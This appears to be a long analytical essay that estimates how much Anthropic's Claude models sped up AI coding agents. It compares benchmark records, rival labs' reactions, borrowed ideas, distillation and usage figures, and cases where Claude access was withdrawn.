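Claude's one clear record on SWE-bench Verified came on 22 October 2024, when the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed that score 50 days later and DeepSeek's R1 passed it after 90 days, but both used scaffolds that choose among several candidate fixes. OpenAI's o1 fell 0.1 percentage points short. Without Anthropic's models, the record would therefore have reached this level between seven weeks and three months later, depending on which result counts as a fair match.

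After that, the answer depends on whether we date scores by announcement or by release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a score of 71.7%. By announcement date, OpenAI was then the first to reach every level from 52% to 71.7%, and removing Claude delays none of them. But only a small group of testers could use o3 until 16 April 2025. By then Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 62.3%, had been on sale for 51 days. By release date, Claude was first to 60%, and removing it causes a delay of up to seven weeks.

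Other people at the time evidently counted by release. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Aaron Staley replied to tdo (2025) that the best score was about 64% in April 2025 and 75% that August. The April figure makes sense only if o3 is excluded.

Release dates are better for a question about products, because programmers can't use a model until it is released. Announcement dates are more informative about capability, because they are closer to when OpenAI had the model.

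The benchmark record is of little use after the summer of 2025. The best score rose only about six points between August 2025 and February 2026, which is too little to distinguish real progress from the effects of the faulty tasks and memorized fixes that OpenAI's audit found.

### Epoch's indices

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 models set a new record on this index. Only one, Claude 3 Opus, was Anthropic's. It led GPT-4 by 0.8 points for 40 days in early 2024, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Removing Anthropic's models therefore barely changes the records for general ability before 2026.

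Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly below o1 on the general index, 141.6 against 142.3, but its METR time horizon (version 1.0) was 56 minutes, compared with 39 for o1. Anthropic's model was better at working through software tasks, though not stronger overall, which fits the company's stated choice to put somewhat less effort into contest problems.

The same pattern returned in 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the index by subject.

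| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

The overall record grew by about 15.5 points a year after early 2024. If the software index grows at the same pace, Claude's three-point lead is worth

$$\frac{3}{15.5} \times 12 \approx 2.3 \text{ months}$$

If progress has since become twice as fast, as some evidence suggests, the lead is just over one month. An index like this averages many tests, so a few unusual tasks matter less than in METR's suite. But a three-point difference is about the size of the error margins Epoch gave for the best models of late 2025.

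High scores on the index also don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of them, including the two that topped the overall index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Since both companies' agents still fell short, we can't tell from the index which company would reach that standard first, or by how much.

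### What sped up progress in 2024

If Anthropic had a large effect on the whole field, it might show in the trend as well as in the order of the releases. The trend did speed up in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the overall index and found that the record rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. In METR's data, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out between the two dates.

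The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch's 90% interval for the start of the faster rise runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which would fit many explanations. More importantly, all 11 models that set an overall record after April 2024 came from OpenAI or Google, so Anthropic's own models can't have caused the faster rise.

METR's record includes Anthropic's models, so we can fit the trend with and without them. From September 2024 to November 2025, the version 1.0 record doubles every 136 days with Claude and every 145 days without it. METR's fit from January 2024 gives 109 days, so the choice of starting date matters far more than whether we include Claude. Without Claude, the record stays below ten minutes from November 2023 until o1-preview passes 20 minutes in September 2024, which makes the break in 2024 sharper and somewhat later.

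OpenAI must have begun work on o1 before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, because o1-preview followed only 12 weeks later, and OpenAI could hardly have devised, trained and tested a new kind of model that quickly. This makes it less likely that Anthropic caused the acceleration indirectly, by pushing OpenAI to work on reasoning models.

Reasoning models explain the data better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. Across three of its four measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. This is roughly what we would expect if the gains came from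 training models to use tools and check their work, although the fourth measure has only a year of results from before reasoning models.

One objection is that o1-preview came out a few weeks after Epoch's interval for the break had ended. This mismatch may come from the earlier method, which forces the two lines to meet. If progress jumped in September, the best connected lines may have to bend before the jump. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025, compared with 210 historically. By these estimates, most of the acceleration came after o1, not in the summer of 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released.

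DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a small controlled comparison because they share the same base model, but R1 also had reasoning training. METR's version 1.0 time horizons were 18 minutes for V3 and 27 for R1. But Anthropic got a similar gain without releasing a reasoning model, from 19 minutes for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 30 for the updated one four months later. The error margins are wide in both cases, but reasoning training was probably not the only way to lengthen time horizons.

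Spending is the other possible explanation, but total training compute fits the record badly. On Epoch's rough estimates, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet took only about 30% more computing power to train than the original GPT-4, yet its horizon was three and a half times as long. Grok 4 took more than seven times as much as GPT-5 and had a shorter horizon. Spending on reinforcement learning fits better. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the move to version 1.1, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of the budget. A company can multiply a small budget item several times without raising the total much, but it can't do so for long.

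These explanations overlap too much to separate fully. Epoch notes that reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months. Several companies were pursuing each of them, and OpenAI was the first to release the result.

Anthropic's role in a second acceleration may be larger. METR had access to evidence from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. If so, an earlier coding agent also brings the next model forward. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that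 METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much of the speedup was particular to Anthropic and how much any company with a good agent would have gained.

### Reactions and held-back models

The recalculation holds rivals' release dates fixed, and a small change in their pace would outweigh everything in the tables. Suppose that Anthropic's presence changed rivals' speed from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 onwards. GPT-5.2 came out nearly 18 months later. If rivals had worked at a fraction $s$ of their actual speed, then a level they reached after $T$ months would have come later by

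$$T\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right)$$

If the other labs had progressed at 90% of their actual speed, a model at GPT-5.2's level would have arrived about two months later, in addition to the 17-day delay in the table. At 110%, it would have arrived 1.6 months earlier, and the world without Claude would have had a four-hour agent before the real world did.

The calculation understates Anthropic's effect if other companies learned from Claude or hurried because of it. Their models would then have come out later without Claude, but the calculation keeps their actual release dates.

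The recalculation overstates Anthropic's effect if other developers had better models they hadn't yet released. The version of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 may have differed from the one it released in April, but if it was about as good, OpenAI could have passed the one-hour mark before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, and the longest delay in the version 1.1 table would disappear.

The calculation also overstates the effect if rivals would have focused more on coding without Anthropic. In early 2025, OpenAI already had a model with about the same general ability as Claude, but it was weaker on long software tasks. Training on more of those tasks was a known remedy, and o3, released four months after o1, had more than twice its time horizon. A company whose models had less general ability would have needed much longer to catch up.

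## How OpenAI and other labs reacted to Anthropic

Whether rivals would have moved more slowly without Claude depends on what they were planning before it pulled ahead. Most of the evidence is about OpenAI. The fullest account is a March 2026 WIRED investigation based on more than 30 interviews, and several OpenAI employees have told parts of the same story elsewhere.

### How OpenAI lost its early lead

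In 2021 OpenAI had the first widely used code model, Codex, which powered GitHub Copilot. According to WIRED, the company then broke up the Codex team, left coding to Copilot, and focused on multimodal agents, which handle images and other media as well as text. In March 2023 OpenAI gave outside developers three days' notice that it was shutting off Codex. Willison (2023) argued in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that this was a serious strategic mistake because it shook developers' trust in OpenAI just as competitors were appearing.

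Anthropic had released its first Claude model only a week earlier, so it can't have caused OpenAI to neglect coding. OpenAI's newer general models could also write code, so shutting off the old model wasn't necessarily neglect.

The more serious mistake was probably in training. WIRED quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calling the need to train on messy repositories "a lesson that we were delayed on". Hanson Wang, a researcher on the later Codex team, explains the problem in *OpenAI Codex Team*, a 2025 podcast from Sequoia Capital, which has invested in OpenAI. He says the company's reasoning models beat almost everyone at OpenAI in programming contests but weren't that good at writing code a professional would merge.

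Contest problems come with clean tests, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning, but real projects often lack such tests. Wang once looked through the code of a startup that OpenAI had acquired, hoping to use it for training, and found that it had no unit tests. His team had to build realistic practice environments for the model, which he says they were learning to do the hard way.

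Anthropic had already written in February 2025 that it was optimising somewhat less for contests. If OpenAI changed its training because it could see Anthropic's choice working, that is a reaction effect. But complaints from OpenAI's own users about code they couldn't merge could also have led to the change. We can't tell which it was from Brockman's remark or Wang's.

### What OpenAI had before Claude Code

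OpenAI had reasons to worry well before the Claude Code preview of February 2025. Cursor, a startup it had funded, made Claude its default model in July 2024. That autumn, OpenAI's leaders were shocked to find Anthropic's model ahead at programming on OpenAI's internal benchmarks, as The Information reported at the time. Programming was one of the main reasons people paid for ChatGPT. Rivals could also see that the market was growing. The Decoder's *Anthropic challenges OpenAI's dominance in AI coding* reported that Anthropic's coding revenue had grown tenfold in three months.

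OpenAI responded by putting more effort into programming tools, according to another article in The Information. It planned some features to connect its models to code editors and others to take on larger tasks.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, recalls in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that in November 2024 the company set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. By December, according to WIRED, small groups inside OpenAI were working on coding agents, and there was a command-line demo called Jam.

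OpenAI made other early attempts besides Jam. In Latent Space's *ChatGPT Codex*, an interview from the day the cloud agent launched, product lead Alexander Embiricos describes many experiments at OpenAI that gave reasoning models a terminal. A designer showed him one called Scientist, which changed its own code while it was running. Much of what the teams learned went into Codex CLI. Another member of the Codex team told Cerebral Valley, a technology newsletter, about building prototypes in late 2024, in the belief that the bottleneck had shifted from the models to finding a safe way to deploy them. French-Owen counts three or four Codex prototypes before OpenAI decided to push for a launch.

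OpenAI didn't get the idea of a terminal agent from Claude Code. It had already been running something similar for months when it released Codex CLI, seven weeks after Claude Code came out. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, understandably wrote that day that Codex CLI looked like OpenAI's version of Claude Code, apart from being open source.

OpenAI's push to launch its cloud agent came after Claude Code. WIRED dates OpenAI's sprint team to March 2025. French-Owen describes a slightly chaotic merger of two teams, followed by seven weeks of work from the first line of code to the launch. The agent launched on 16 May, so that work would have begun around 28 March, a month after the Claude Code preview. The team had roughly 17 people, including about eight engineers and four researchers, in a company of more than 3,000. When it asked for help from experienced ChatGPT engineers, two joined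 the next day.

OpenAI also agreed to buy Windsurf, the maker of the AI editor, for about $3 billion, but the deal had collapsed by July. OpenAI probably would not have offered that much if it had been satisfied with its own coding products, although it may have wanted Windsurf's users more than its technology.

### Already on the way, or pushed?

These dates support two readings. On the first, OpenAI was already on its way to a coding agent and was only a few months behind. It had the goal, the prototypes and the o3 model before anyone outside Anthropic could use Claude Code. Its own deadline was the end of 2025, about seven and a half months after it released the cloud agent. If OpenAI would have met that deadline anyway, Claude Code sped up the product by at most that much, and possibly not at all.

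On the second reading, OpenAI moved fast because Anthropic had. The seven-week sprint supports this, since if 17 people could build the product in that time, the amount of work wasn't what had delayed it. OpenAI could have built it months earlier if it had decided to, and a competitor's success can quickly change that sort of decision.

However, the seven weeks covered only the last step. The cloud agent's model was a version of o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024. French-Owen also credits systems that other teams had already built for running code in containers and for reinforcement learning. Claude Code came too late to have affected most of this earlier work.

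French-Owen remembers feeling pressure by February 2025. He attributes it to how useful the models had become and to the explosion of "vibe coding" tools, which let people describe what they want and barely look at the code. He doesn't mention Claude Code as a cause, but several of the leading vibe coding tools used Claude. In a blog post of 11 February 2025, while still at OpenAI, he wrote that he had been building side projects with Cursor and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If OpenAI's engineers were using Claude in their spare time, some of the market pressure came from Anthropic.

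Much therefore depends on whether we imagine removing only Claude Code or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. The plans from November and December 2024 rule out Claude Code as the origin of OpenAI's project, but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because OpenAI set its goal only weeks after its leaders saw Claude ahead on their own benchmarks. To rule out Sonnet too, we would need evidence of similar plans from before the summer of 2024.

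OpenAI's prototypes are less likely than its company-wide goal to have depended on Claude. Once OpenAI had a reasoning model, giving it a terminal was an obvious experiment, and researchers could try it without asking permission. It is less certain that management would have made a coding agent a priority for 2025 without Claude, since the earlier coding prototypes had not led to much.

This uncertainty affects the product record's estimate of a nearly five-month wait without Claude, which depends on Codex CLI still coming out in April 2025. If OpenAI had taken until the end of 2025, the wait for its agent would have been 13 months. But Jules, which Google had announced before the Claude Code preview, would have limited the wait for any agent to about six months, if programmers had found it good enough.

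### An earlier case with a known plan

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 they heard rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Sam Altman told staff to get a product ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later, on 30 November, months before the March date. Reuters attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter.

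If OpenAI would otherwise have kept to a March release, a rumor about Anthropic brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months, before Anthropic had released anything. That would be a large effect. The earlier release could also have brought coding agents forward indirectly, since ChatGPT's success drew money and people into the field.

The effect on capability was probably smaller than three and a half months, though, because OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Similarly, a company can release the coding agent it has much sooner when a rival appears, but it can't train a better model in two weeks.

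### What the interviews are worth

Interviews given years later are fairly good evidence that a project existed. Several OpenAI employees remember coding prototypes from late 2024, and Latent Space mentions leaks about OpenAI's coding agents in January 2025, before Claude Code was public. Brockman's admission that OpenAI was late is also credible, because executives seldom benefit from inventing a mistake.

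The interviews are much worse evidence of why OpenAI did something, and worse still of what it would have done without Anthropic. People who know how things turned out may remember more urgency or foresight than they had. OpenAI's staff also have an interest in appearing both original and quick. And the more than 30 interviews are not fully independent if many of the people worked together and have been telling each other the same story since.

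For this reason, The Information's reports and French-Owen's February 2025 blog post deserve extra weight. They give little detail, but nobody writing them knew that Claude Code would succeed. Staffing plans and computing budgets from 2024 would be better evidence than either.

### The refocus of 2026

By September 2025, some observers thought OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic. Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* described Anthropic's lead as lasting a little over a year, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex. According to Daily Sabah, a powerful update to Claude Code in late 2025 put Anthropic ahead again, and OpenAI moved more resources into Codex.

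In the spring of 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI couldn't afford to be distracted by "side quests". Quartz's *OpenAI is refocusing on coding tools and enterprise customers*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, reports that OpenAI had been working on a video generator called Sora, a web browser, hardware and shopping features, while computing power moved unpredictably between teams. Altman and the head of research, Mark Chen, were now choosing what to cut. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz said to Brockman that OpenAI had shut down video generation and was preparing a "superapp" for business and coding.

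This is the clearest case of a reaction to Anthropic, because a senior OpenAI executive named Anthropic as a rival and the company then cut the Sora app. But we shouldn't attribute all of that decision to Anthropic. Sora had topped Apple's App Store and then lost its audience, so OpenAI might have cut it anyway. A successful competitor is also a convenient explanation to give staff whose projects are about to end.

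Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, gives a different account. In *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, Kahn (2026) asked him whether OpenAI's internal "Code Red" had changed how his team worked. Sottiaux dismissed the idea, saying that Codex was a really small team that had been turning down distractions from the start. This fits the first reading, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. That Code Red dated from December 2025 and was mainly about improving ChatGPT under pressure from Google, and Sottiaux gave the interview before Simo's speech. The head of a team is also unlikely to say that it needed a rival to get going.

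Much of the visible rivalry in 2026 was about timing and publicity. Tech Brew (2026) reported that in one week in February, OpenAI released a Mac app for Codex on Monday, Altman revealed on Tuesday that he had hired a safety researcher from Anthropic, and both companies released new models. In April, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex’s agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026) described an overhaul of Codex, which could now click and type on a computer in the background, as OpenAI fighting back against Anthropic. Bringing a launch forward by a few days to spoil a rival's announcement hardly changes how fast the models improve.

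The shift of computing power and staff matters more, though it came too late to affect the arrival of the first good agents. If it made OpenAI's work on coding 10% faster from April 2026, OpenAI would gain about three and a half weeks over the eight months to December. If it made the work 50% faster, the gain would be four months. No published account gives enough detail about computing budgets to choose between such figures.

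### Google, Microsoft and the rest

There is less evidence about other companies, and Anthropic is often only one of several possible causes of what they did. Within days of the collapse of OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of his colleagues as part of a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Google was clearly very eager to hire people who could build coding agents. But it already had its own coding agent, Jules, and the immediate opportunity came from OpenAI's failed purchase.

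Microsoft reacted mostly as a customer, by offering Claude inside GitHub Copilot. In early 2026 it also launched an agent called Copilot Tasks. Kahn describes the launch as part of a rush that followed OpenClaw, a hugely popular open-source agent that works with any company's model. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, built OpenClaw, and OpenAI soon hired him. The push for Copilot Tasks therefore seems to have come more from an individual than from any lab.

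Meta released a coding agent, Muse Code, in 2026, well after the others. Willison (2026) saw it as part of Meta's effort to make its model good at long sequences of tool use, which he considers the most important characteristic of a model now. If he is right, a lab has a reason to build a coding agent even if no competitor sells one, because building one helps improve its model. xAI released a cheap coding model in August 2025, but we can't infer from the release date alone whether Claude influenced it.

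Anthropic, Cursor's most important supplier, began selling a competing product, Claude Code, in 2025, and that October Cursor released a model of its own. Cursor already had good reasons to do this, since it was paying other companies for nearly every request, but Claude Code must have made depending on Anthropic look riskier. In terms of the racing model, Anthropic may therefore have added an independent competitor.

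Anthropic also reacted to OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah, Dario Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Anthropic's first reasoning model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the lead that OpenAI later tried to close came from what Anthropic had learned from OpenAI.

### Ideas that moved between the labs

The table lists six ideas that one of the two companies released and the other adopted. The last column gives a forerunner from elsewhere, if there was one.

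| Idea | First of the two | The other | Lag | Forerunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, August 2024 | Anthropic, October 2024 | 2 months | SWE-bench, from university researchers |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI, September 2024 | Anthropic, February 2025 | 5 months | No comparable product |
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic, November 2024 | OpenAI, March 2025 | 4 months | Each company's own tool formats |
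| Terminal agent | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Under 2 months | Aider, 2023 |
| Cloud agent | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, October 2025 | 5 months | Devin, March 2024 |
| Skills | Anthropic, October 2025 | OpenAI, by February 2026 | Under 5 months | Cursor's rules files |

Anthropic and other labs borrowed from each other, each time within about five months. But these lags don't measure how long the second company would have taken on its own. Jam shows that OpenAI had a terminal agent before it could have copied one, so it may have built one first. Anthropic could have taken well over five months to develop reasoning models on its own, because it apparently changed course only after seeing that they worked.

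The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared way of connecting AI systems to other software. Suppose a programmer wants an agent to read bug reports from an issue tracker. The tracker's company runs a small program, called an MCP server, that can list the available actions, such as searching for a report, and the input each one needs. The agent's scaffold fetches this list and passes it to the model. When the model requests an action, the scaffold forwards the request to the server and returns the result to the model.

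With a shared protocol, each side has to do the work only once. Connecting $m$ agents to $n$ services separately requires $m \times n$ pieces of software, while a shared protocol requires $m + n$. For 5 agents and 40 services, that is 45 instead of 200.

MCP spread because Anthropic gave it away and its competitors adopted it, which suggests they had no better standard ready. Without Anthropic, the industry might have spent some months with incompatible formats, but this probably wouldn't have delayed coding agents by much. A coding agent with a shell can already run most of a programmer's tools, and mini-SWE-agent does well on bug fixes with only a shell. MCP matters more for office work, where information is spread across many online services.

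Skills are even simpler. A skill is a folder of written instructions for some kind of task, sometimes with scripts, and the model reads the full text only when the task comes up. By the time of Kahn's interview, Codex used skills too, and Sottiaux said that marketplaces for them were emerging. The notes to another interview with Sottiaux, by the software company LinearB, link to Agent Skills as an open standard. The idea is easy to copy because skills are mostly text files, and somebody else would surely have had it before long.

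Anthropic followed its rivals into cloud agents. When it launched Claude Code for the web, Willison called it Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules, and said its design was very similar. OpenAI had committed to this design early. According to French-Owen, the team wanted users to treat the agent as a co-worker who goes away and comes back with a pull request. He admits this was a gamble, because the models of the time could work for minutes but not yet for hours. Having the programmer watch the agent work, as Claude Code did, suited the models of 2025 better.

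This difference could be Anthropic's most important contribution to the form these products took. OpenAI prototyped both designs and put its sprint team on the one that needed stronger models. If Claude Code hadn't shown how much programmers liked an agent in the terminal, OpenAI might have taken longer to give that version the same attention. But OpenAI hadn't overlooked the terminal version, since it released Codex CLI a month before the cloud agent.

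### Training on Claude's answers

Companies can also borrow from a strong model without knowing how it was made, by training their own models to imitate its answers. This is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said MiniMax mainly targeted coding and tool use.

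Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, replied that Anthropic had itself stolen training data on a massive scale, and pointed to the money it had paid to settle claims over this. His reply accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy but does not dispute the numbers. Anthropic does have a reason to make the problem look big, since it used its own accusation to argue for strict limits on chip exports to China.

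Open research gives some idea of how much such data could help. If an exchange is a single turn, and an attempt at a task takes about 47 turns as in Cui and colleagues' training run, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to roughly 277,000 attempts, Moonshot's to 72,000 and DeepSeek's to 3,200. Orchard's imitation training used about 107,000 recorded attempts, and SWE-smith's used about 5,000. So the two larger collections could have made a real difference to a coding agent, if the labs used them for that. DeepSeek's is much too small to explain the quality of its models, although even a few thousand good examples can be useful.

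Without Claude, these labs would have had other models to distill. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. The labs would therefore have lost the difference between Claude and the next best model, which for coding was noticeable but not enormous.

Distillation probably did not change when the first good coding agent arrived, because the Chinese models were behind the frontier. It may have made cheap agents available sooner and allowed more companies to build them. Cursor's Composer 2.5, for example, started from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. If Moonshot did train Kimi on Claude's answers, part of both models' skill came from Anthropic, even though they look independent of the leading American labs. Deleting only Claude from the benchmark records would not remove that contribution.

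## Usage data and cases where Claude was withdrawn

A rival lab can match Claude on a benchmark without persuading programmers to change how they work, so the adoption of coding agents may have depended on Anthropic more than their capability did. One source of evidence is that some products grew very quickly once they had Claude. Another is what happened when people lost access to it, which is the closest real-world test of removing Anthropic.

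### Products that took off with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Bolt is a website where people describe an app in plain language and get a working one without installing anything. Its maker, StackBlitz, first tried to build it in January and February 2024 with the best models of the time. The chief executive, Eric Simons, recalls in Latent Space's *Bolt.new, Flow Engineering for Code Agents, and >$8m ARR in 2 months* that those models weren't accurate or fast enough. StackBlitz shelved the idea and revived it after previewing newer models. Contrary Research, which publishes startup profiles, identifies Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the decisive model. StackBlitz got early access in June 2024, committed to Bolt in July and launched it in October.

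Bolt is the clearest case of a product that failed on earlier models and worked on Claude, because the company and the idea stayed the same while the model changed. Four weeks after the launch, Bolt's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $4 million. After two months, it was over $8 million according to Latent Space and $20 million according to Contrary Research. Latent Space warns that some of its figures are off.

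Bolt also relied on software that StackBlitz had spent seven years developing, which runs a complete programming environment inside a browser tab. Simons thinks this mattered most to people who had never programmed and couldn't set one up themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4o also came out between the failed attempt and the successful one. If it was good enough too, Bolt could have launched at about the same time without Claude.

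Cursor's growth is harder to interpret because we can't tell how much of it came from Claude. The company made Claude its default model in July 2024, and its annualized revenue had reached $500 million by May 2025, according to an estimate in *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding* by Sacra, which researches private companies for investors. Cursor also released its agent and many other features in those ten months. Truell's recollection that Claude surprised his staff in their own tests is better evidence than the revenue.

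By early 2026, Cursor's annualized revenue was about $2 billion, even though Anthropic had been selling a competing product, Claude Code. So at least at first, Claude Code seems to have enlarged the market more than it took customers from Cursor.

### Users, revenue and share of code

Press reports often compare agents by number of users, but OpenAI has changed what it counts. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), published on 2 June, reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users, over six times as many as in February. About 20% were knowledge workers rather than developers. In July, OpenAI switched to a joint count for Codex and ChatGPT Work, its new agent for office tasks. *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that OpenAI did not define an "active" user of the two products. OpenAI also reset everyone's usage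 limits at each new milestone, which gave people a reason to come back.

The widely reported figure of 20 million weekly Codex users, from August 2026, has the same problem. The head of Codex announced it, but internal OpenAI data obtained by CNBC showed about the same number for the company's coding and office agents together, so we don't know how many of the 20 million were programmers.

Revenue is a better measure of use, because people seldom keep paying for a tool they don't use. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly traded or discloses its finances, so analysts rely on third-party spending data (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* put annualized revenue in early 2026 at $2.5 billion for Claude Code, $2 billion for Cursor and $1 billion for Codex. These figures overlap, because Cursor pays Anthropic part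 of its revenue to use Claude.

| Date | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Codex had 5% as many users as Claude Code | Investor-research site |
| January 2026 | Codex had 40% as many users as Claude Code | Investor-research site |
| February 2026 | Claude Code: $2.5 billion in annualized revenue | Estimate |
| 2 June 2026 | Codex: over 5 million weekly users | OpenAI's count |
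| June 2026 | Claude Code: over $14 billion in annualized revenue | Press report |
| 16 July 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT Work: 9 million active users | OpenAI's count |
| 10 August 2026 | Claude Code: $15.1 billion in annualized revenue | Tracker's estimate |
| August 2026 | Codex, apparently with ChatGPT Work: 20 million weekly users | OpenAI's count |

The later revenue figures come from 凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), which took the August figure from TickerTrends, a company that tracks online data. Even the $15 billion figure leaves out much of Anthropic's part in coding. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) puts Anthropic's total annualized revenue at about $65 billion at the end of July, against more than $40 billion for OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's revenue came from selling access to its models, and some of the buyers made other coding tools.

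The share of code that AI writes is the least informative measure. Anthropic disclosed in May 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code, but a team can produce more code without producing better software. The Next Web makes this objection to an OpenAI paper on its employees' use of agents, which has no data on whether they did better work or finished sooner. Meta introduced a leaderboard ranking teams by how much text their AI tools processed, which rewards heavy use whether or not it helps.

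### How far behind was Codex?

The figures of 5% and 40% come from Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) conflicts with them. It reports that Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026 and less than a quarter of Claude Code's users in the first quarter. The two sources may define a user differently, or Claude Code may have widened its lead again after January.

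The disagreement matters less once we convert it into time, using the same formula as for time horizons. Claude Code's estimated revenue rose from $2.5 billion in February to $14 billion in June, which means it doubled about every 1.6 months. If its users increased at the same pace, a product with 40% as many users is

$$1.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{1}{0.4}\right) \approx 2.1 \text{ months}$$

behind. A product with a quarter as many is 3.2 months behind, so the two sources differ by only about a month. At 5%, Codex would have been seven months behind in September 2025. That is probably too low if Claude Code was growing more slowly then.

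These lags describe the world with Claude in it. Without Claude, some of its users would have gone to Codex, which would have grown faster. Others might not have tried an agent until later. Some people use both. Every's *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do* (January 2026) described an author who did most of his coding in Claude Code and had still hit his usage limit on Codex that morning. He would appear in both companies' counts, and if not for the limit, he could have moved all his work to Codex the same day.

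### Windsurf, June 2025

In early June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the main reason was the reported sale of Windsurf to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf replied that it had been willing to pay for all the capacity it needed.

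Users on the free tier or a trial lost direct access to these models but could still use them by buying access from Anthropic and entering their own key. Paying users kept access but faced possible shortages. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reports that Windsurf tried to limit the disruption by cutting the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. The American Bazaar quotes the company as expecting short-term problems, "but we should be fine".

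Windsurf could therefore offer a substitute within days, but it also looked for more access to Claude. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a news roundup, reports that Windsurf quickly found other companies that could run the Claude 3 models for it. It still lacked the new Claude 4 models, which Cursor, Devin and GitHub had received at launch. Windsurf would have had little reason to find other providers if Gemini had been just as good for its users.

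Nobody seems to have published the number of users Windsurf lost because of the cut. Later figures wouldn't isolate its effect, because within weeks Windsurf also lost its chief executive and got a new owner, either of which could have driven users away. The users who cared most about Claude could also move to Cursor, so the case is better evidence of what happens when one company loses Claude than of what would happen if every company did.

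### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*).

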